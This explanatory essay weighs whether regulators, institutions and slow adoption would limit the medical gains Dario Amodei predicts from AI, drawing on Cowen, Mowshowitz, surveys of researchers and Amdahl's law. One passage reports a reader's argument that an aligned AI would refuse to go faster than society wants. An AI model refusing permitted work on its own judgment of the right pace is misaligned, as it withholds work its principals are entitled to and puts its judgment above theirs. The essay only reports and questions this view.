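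In 2013 researchers began a project to show when bone density could be trusted as a substitute for fractures in drug trials. They pooled patient records from past trials and checked whether the drugs that raised density most also prevented the most fractures. In *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker for fracture risk reduction*, Black and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 91,779 people in 23 trials. Differences in hip density explained 73% of the variation between trials in how well drugs prevented spinal fractures, but only 41% for hip fractures. The FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate endpoint for new osteoporosis drugs at the end of 2025.

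AI could have shortened some of those twelve years, especially the cleaning and analysis of data. It could not have supplied the fracture data, which earlier trials had collected over decades at great expense. Companies also had to agree to share their records, and the FDA had to decide how strong a relationship it would accept. The accepted measure is the change in density over 24 months, so even the shortened trial takes longer than Amodei's one year per drug.

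Ageing is a harder case. Researchers have no comparable collection of trials in which drugs slowed human ageing to varying degrees, so an AI would have no such trials to pool.

### Ideas and political will

Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, published in January 2025, makes a more general objection. It argues that intelligence could help to cure cancer but would probably do less to fix the structure of American healthcare or military procurement. People have proposed creative reforms for decades, it argues, but political will is lacking, and "it is not obvious that intelligence itself solves this bottleneck". One example is drugs customised for a single patient, which no conventional large trial could test. An AI might design a sensible way to regulate them, but legislators and officials would still have to adopt it.

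The history of first trials in people supports this objection. The US could have copied the Australian scheme for decades, but the political will to reform finally came from fear of losing an industry. BioCentury attributes the change to competition from China, Australia and other countries, and describes officials working across agencies and party lines. HHS notes that China's share of the world's Phase I trials passed America's in 2021. The reforms continued after the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, resigned in May 2026, a month before HHS launched its plan.

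Amodei has given several answers over time. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that needless bureaucracy is hard to tell apart from real protection, and that the regulatory part of the problem would be harder to change. Telling the two apart is hard partly because people lack information, which AI could help provide. For example, a model could search decades of trial records to find which safety tests caught a danger and which never did. Its findings would make reform easier to defend, though they could not settle how much risk the public should accept.

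In February 2026 he told Patel that a surge of new drugs would jam the approval pipeline, but that regulators in rich countries struggle to stop something that is clearly valuable. This suggests an indirect way for AI to create political will. If AI produced an obvious cure for a common cancer, patients and their families would press for access, and delay would hurt politicians. The argument works best once a drug's benefit is visible. A promising drug that has not yet entered a trial has no grateful patients to campaign for it, and the people it might have saved do not know that it could have helped them.

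### The reforms Amodei wants

By June 2026 Amodei was asking governments to act in advance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he predicted that AI would "simply jam or overload" the regulatory system without reform. Agencies designed their procedures on the assumption that most drug candidates fail and that many are unsafe, and he expects AI to make that assumption less accurate. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods for:

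- predicting how a drug moves through the body and what it does there;
- predicting toxicity, to avoid tests in several animal species;
- choosing doses, so that trials need to test fewer of them;
- validating biomarkers from large datasets;
- simulating or reconstructing a comparison group, so that trials recruit fewer people;
- developing surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and diseases that destroy nerve cells.

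He also wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval for treatments that work unexpectedly well, and suggests that democracies harmonise their approval rules.

The request to set standards early is sensible because it doesn't commit an agency to anything if the methods fail. Some of this work has begun, and HHS lists draft guidance from March 2026 on alternatives to animal testing. The proposals for comparison groups and surrogate endpoints carry more risk. A simulated control group can mislead if the real patients differ from the simulated ones in ways nobody measured. The fluoride trial shows how a surrogate endpoint can fail.

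Amodei's emphasis has changed more than his underlying view. In both essays he says that strong drugs will need smaller trials and that better science can replace some testing. But in 2024 he treated delays of about a year as compatible with his forecast, and mentioned institutional reform mainly as something AI might help with. In 2026 he starts from a process that takes seven to eight years and asks people to change it before the drugs arrive. He is partly conceding to the Arena essay, because he now makes the benefits of AI depend on political action that AI does not itself provide.

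### Stricter rules for AI, faster ones for medicine

The same essay calls for tougher regulation of AI itself. Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compares this with the regulation of aeroplanes, cars and drugs, so he is proposing a review process for AI somewhat like the one he finds too slow for medicines.

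He defends the difference by arguing that AI's dangers are new and could emerge very quickly, while medical regulators face familiar dangers and a growing volume of products. Another reason to treat them differently is that a drug's side effects fall mainly on patients who chose to take it, and doctors can usually stop prescribing it, whereas an AI-assisted biological weapon could kill people who had no say. The proposed gate is also narrower than the FDA's, because a developer would not have to prove that its model was useful.

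The two positions are therefore compatible in principle but can conflict in practice. A model that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing pathogens, and blocking it would delay the medicines. Amodei also admits that rules for AI can go wrong. He writes that under Anthropic's safety policy, requirements of little value can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks go unforeseen. Anthropic also has an interest in both proposals, because faster approvals would help its drug programmes and a large company can bear the cost of testing more easily than a small rival.

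### Courts, public services and poor countries

Amodei's hopes for other institutions are more tentative. He calls his ideas about government "somewhat vague" and possibly "unrealistically utopian". In the 2024 essay, he suggests that AI could help judges apply imprecise legal standards more consistently, because it can make fuzzy judgements repeatably. He does not propose replacing judges. Researchers could examine a model for hidden bias more thoroughly than they could examine a person, although a biased model would repeat the same error in every court that used it.

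Public services look more promising because people often fail to receive what the law already grants them. An AI could tell someone which benefits they qualify for and help them fill in the forms. Legislatures wouldn't have to create new rights, but the agency would still need the staff and money to honour the claims.

Amodei sees ways technology could reduce the demands on weak institutions in poor countries. For example, a malaria vaccine that works after one dose takes far less organisation to deliver than repeated treatment. Improving economic policy is harder, but he notes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century after planners made a few good decisions. He imagines AI advisers matching or exceeding that. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year, half from better decisions and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, sub-Saharan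 Africa's income per person would rise from about $2,000 to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, ignoring population growth.

Corruption could defeat this plan, since it keeps countries poor and poverty encourages more corruption. An AI could trace missing money or recommend a better procurement system, but the officials who would have to adopt its advice may profit from the corruption.

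## How much institutions would slow progress overall

Institutions can delay each drug's arrival to patients or limit how many drugs reach them each year. Suppose AI makes drug discovery ten times faster for ten years, so that each year produces as many new drugs as ten years did before. If every drug waits 7.5 years for approval, in line with Amodei's estimate for the current process, only the drugs discovered in the first 2.5 years reach patients within the decade, which is 25 years' worth at the old pace. If every drug waits one year, 90 years' worth reach patients.

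Both figures assume that regulators can handle ten times as many applications. The table shows what happens if they can't. It leaves out drugs that were already in trials when the decade began.

| Drugs the system can handle each year | 7.5-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's number | 25 years' worth | 90 years' worth |
| Twice today's number | 5 years' worth | 18 years' worth |
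| Today's number | 2.5 years' worth | 9 years' worth |

In the bottom row, patients get no more new drugs than they would have without AI, although companies could send their best candidates forward. A long delay does less lasting harm than a shortage of capacity. With enough capacity, all 90 years' worth of drugs would still arrive under the longer delay, but 6.5 years later.

Delay matters more when researchers have to learn from one drug before they design the next. Amodei expects treatments to need "a few tries". Three successive tries would take three years at one year each, and up to 22.5 years at 7.5 years each. His forecast of 5 to 10 years therefore depends on both short delays and high throughput.

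### Cowen's case for slower progress

Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay, but wrote on Marginal Revolution in October 2024 that he saw institutional and legal constraints as "more binding than Dario does" and expected slower progress. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of approval will limit progress until the FDA "gets its act together".

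Cowen's argument answers Amodei directly, and it concerns how many drugs can be tested and reviewed in a given time. A drug with a large effect may need a smaller trial, but ten such drugs still need ten trials and ten reviews. Cowen allows that the FDA's capacity could improve, and he doesn't estimate how many more drugs it could handle today. By June 2026 Amodei had accepted much of Cowen's point, predicting that AI would overload the regulatory system without reform.

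Cowen also uses the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, the worst performer determines how well the whole group does. A basketball team with one poor defender keeps conceding points because the player that defender guards can keep taking open shots. Cowen expects humans to become the weakest members of teams that include AI, and he therefore expects much of the AI's extra intelligence to be wasted. This applies to medicine wherever a person must approve a protocol, enrol a patient or sign off a result. It applies less in the laboratory if AI takes over the whole research process, as Amodei expects.

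Cowen also argues that as some industries become more productive, the less productive ones tend to take up a growing share of the economy, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Many of the less productive ones are run by the government or depend on its money, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly. Suppose half of all work becomes ten times as productive, the other half doesn't change, and people still want both kinds of product in the same proportions. Total output then rises by a factor of only 1.8, and the unchanged half takes up 91% of all working time.

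He adds that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, although he expects AI to spread faster. He also says that North American growth has rarely been far from 2% a year, and he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point. An economy that grew by 2.5% a year instead of 2% would be about 16% larger after 30 years.

Cowen's guess is hard to compare with Amodei's forecast for medicine. AI could compress a century of progress in biology into far less time even if economic growth stayed modest, because GDP counts what people spend on a cure, not the years of life it gives them. The guess is harder to reconcile with Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth in poor countries.

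### The case for faster progress

Other readers thought Amodei too cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86* (2024), liked the essay but expected medicine to move faster. He agreed that physical tasks would limit speed, but thought the society Amodei describes would be rich enough, and interested enough in the results, to go extremely fast. It could run many experiments in parallel, accept some waste, stop protecting the integrity of the process at every step, and design alternative experiments that avoid ethical and regulatory restrictions.

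Money and motivation help, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed, but even the trials for those vaccines took months. Mowshowitz's argument also assumes that society would agree to relax its checks, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, read the essay as a lower bound on what AI could do once the biggest risks were out of the way. Paul Crowley, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, found it strange to imagine a million Nobel-level experts thinking at 100 times human speed and then ask what happens if "sci-fi" outcomes somehow fail to occur. He thought they would occur almost immediately, but he didn't explain how in his short remark. For medicine to change that fast, AI would need some substitute for growing cells and following patients, such as highly accurate simulations.

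One reader of the post defended the moderate pace on different grounds. The reader argued that markets might push for more speed than society wants, but that an aligned AI would care about society's wishes and refuse to go faster. Mowshowitz replied that this was a possible position but probably not what Amodei meant, and that Amodei should be much more explicit if it was.

In a footnote to the essay, Amodei expects some people to find his predictions tame, and replies that tameness is good for society. He calls his pace "probably close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence". But his main argument for 5 to 10 years rests on how long experiments take and which discoveries depend on others. That estimate would be the same if society could absorb any amount of change, so the footnote seems to offer reassurance about the pace more than a reason for it. His 2026 proposal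 for legal speed limits on AI development suggests that he doesn't expect aligned AI to set the pace by itself.

### Amdahl's law and the tenfold estimate

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how the slow part of a task limits the whole. If N processors can share a fraction p of the task, and the rest must run in sequence, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of a task can be split among processors, 10 processors make the task 5.3 times faster and 100 make it 9.2 times faster. Adding more can never make it more than ten times faster, because the other 10% still takes the same amount of time. Amodei mentioned this rule, Amdahl's law, to Patel in February 2026. He estimated that AI coding tools sped up the overall work of building models by only 15% to 20%, even though some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code.

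Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses the law to derive Amodei's tenfold figure. Liang supposes that about 90% of scientific work is routine and that AI agents can speed it up almost without limit. The other 10% consists of new insights, which must come one after another because each depends on understanding the last. Science as a whole can then speed up at most tenfold, which turns a century of progress into ten years.

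The bottleneck in this model is human insight, not institutions. Liang treats clinical trials and regulatory approval as further delays outside the model. The match with Amodei's number also means less than it seems, because Liang assumes the 90% without measuring it, and a share of 80% or 95% would give a ceiling of 5 or 20. Amodei reaches ten by almost the opposite reasoning. He expects AI to supply the insights, many in parallel, and experiments to be the bottleneck.

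### What biomedical researchers expect

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues estimated how much faster AI could make a research project, from first idea to publication. Based on 20 speed-ups reported in 16 publications, they assumed that current AI can double the speed of research tasks, and that a far more advanced AI could make mental work 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster. Some biological processes, such as the growth of a tumour, take a fixed time.

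Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that AI can speed up, and 3 months of waiting for biological processes. The advanced AI does the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, which cuts the project to 3.6 months, a tenfold improvement. The waiting still takes 3 months, so its share of the project rises from 8% to 83%.

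The team then asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply these figures to projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. Seven thought the figures were too high for forming hypotheses, and seven thought they were too high for carrying out experiments. The researchers also rated twelve factors that might limit the speed-up. The table shows how many called each one a "major" or "crucial" limit.

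| Limiting factor | Major or crucial |
|---|---|
| Scientists' ability to absorb new findings | 6 of 8 |
| Need for human ethical judgement | 5 of 8 |
| Time for institutions and regulators to adapt | 4 of 8 |
| Biological and physical time limits | 4 of 8 |
| Quality and availability of data | 4 of 8 |
| Need for accountable humans | 4 of 8 |
| Need for humans to set goals | 3 of 8 |
| Safety and security | 3 of 8 |
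| Managing very large volumes of data | 3 of 8 |
| Need to test results by experiment | 3 of 7 |
| Resources, energy and infrastructure | 2 of 7 |
| Coordination between people | 2 of 8 |

Institutions and regulators tie for third place with the pace of biology itself. The top factor is how fast scientists can check, understand and build on a large volume of new findings, which is also a human limit but has little to do with law. There were so few respondents that one changed vote could reorder much of the table.

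The survey may understate institutional delay, because it asked people to imagine that ethics committees and journals also used advanced AI. Six of the seven who answered thought ethics approval could then become at least a hundred times faster. Large savings are conceivable because these processes consist largely of waiting. The team cites findings that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round.

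The estimates also stop at publication, before most of the steps a new drug must go through. If a drug from the three-year project needed another 7.5 years to reach approval, AI would cut the total from 126 months to about 94, or by only about a quarter. If approval took one more year instead of 7.5, the total with AI would be about 16 months.

### When reasoning becomes cheap

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. Good ideas then become plentiful, but there is still a shortage of capacity to choose among them, test them in the physical world, establish what the evidence supports, and find an institution with the authority to act on it. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this the "scarcity inversion". In an imagined search for a new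 material, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and simulations narrow them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, and there is enough instrument time to test two.

Mathematics already shows part of the change. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts after giving an internal model about 4,000 open problems. The work needed no laboratory or regulator, but DeBardeleben notes that reviewing the results and absorbing them into the field became the slow part. This delay fits the factor that the Vienna researchers' respondents rated highest. The results also count against Liang's view that new insights have to come from people, at least in mathematics.

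AI could presumably help with choosing and checking too. DeBardeleben agrees, but says reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made or the authority of a public body. Someone must also answer for a decision to accept a risk, and institutions cannot yet hold an AI accountable as they can a person.

Amodei mostly describes institutions as obstacles. If approvals also provide accountability, a faster process would still have to provide it. That need not take long, since an official can accept responsibility in a day once the evidence is available. DeBardeleben doesn't estimate the delay, and works for a laboratory that would become more important if the argument is right.

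### From approval to use

An approved drug still has to reach people who are willing to take it, and Amodei is optimistic about this step. He grants that developing drugs is too cumbersome, but says that medicines, once developed, are generally used, unlike many other working technologies. He credits this point to Matt Yglesias.

Amodei's contrast between individual choices and collective political decisions is useful, but medicine involves both. An insurer or a government often decides whether to pay, so an expensive cure may reach few people even if everyone wants it. Amodei expects markets to bring prices down and citizens of rich countries to demand access.

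He worries more that people who opt out could end up as a "dystopian underclass". He hopes better scientific understanding, perhaps with AI's help, will persuade them, and he suspects the problem will fade over time.

Mowshowitz is less troubled, because he thinks refusal mainly hurts the person who refuses. That is true of a cancer drug but not of a vaccine against a contagious disease. If each infected person would infect five others when no one is immune, at least 80% of people must be immune to stop the disease from spreading, so even a perfect vaccine would fail to stop it if a quarter of people refused.

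Distributing a vaccine takes time even when few people refuse it. Amodei told Patel that it took a year and a half to get the COVID-19 vaccine to everyone. He also said that a polio vaccine had existed for 50 years and the world was still trying to eradicate the disease, which he called the most difficult case. The first polio vaccine dates from 1955, so the world has had one for longer than he said.

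### Two fast exponentials

In the same interview, Amodei described AI's progress as two fast exponentials, quantities that multiply by a similar factor each year. One is the models' capability, and the other is diffusion, their spread into actual use, which follows some way behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

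Patel called diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He said that when a model fails to do a job, people blame slow adoption instead of the model. He argued that AI should be easier to take on than a human employee. It can read a company's files in minutes, its copies can share what they know, and an employer can "hire" more copies of a model that has worked well. Yet companies still hire people and pay them more than $50 trillion a year, which suggests to him that the models lack abilities that people have.

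Amodei agreed that the models were not yet a country of geniuses, but said diffusion was also a real limit. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Individual developers and start-ups adopt it many months before large companies, which have to satisfy lawyers and security staff, persuade managers and plan the rollout to thousands of programmers. This is a good answer to Patel's strongest claim, because every customer gets the same tool, so its weaknesses alone can't easily explain why some adopt it so much later. But the example doesn't show how much of the overall lag comes from institutions, and a new medicine would face trials and regulators that a programming tool does not.

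Amodei's spending suggests that he takes the lag seriously. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic must order computing power long before it knows what it will earn. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if the company bought enough computing power for that and earned only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He thought powerful AI was probably one to three years away, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five. Anthropic therefore bought less computing power than his forecast of AI's capabilities alone would have justified.
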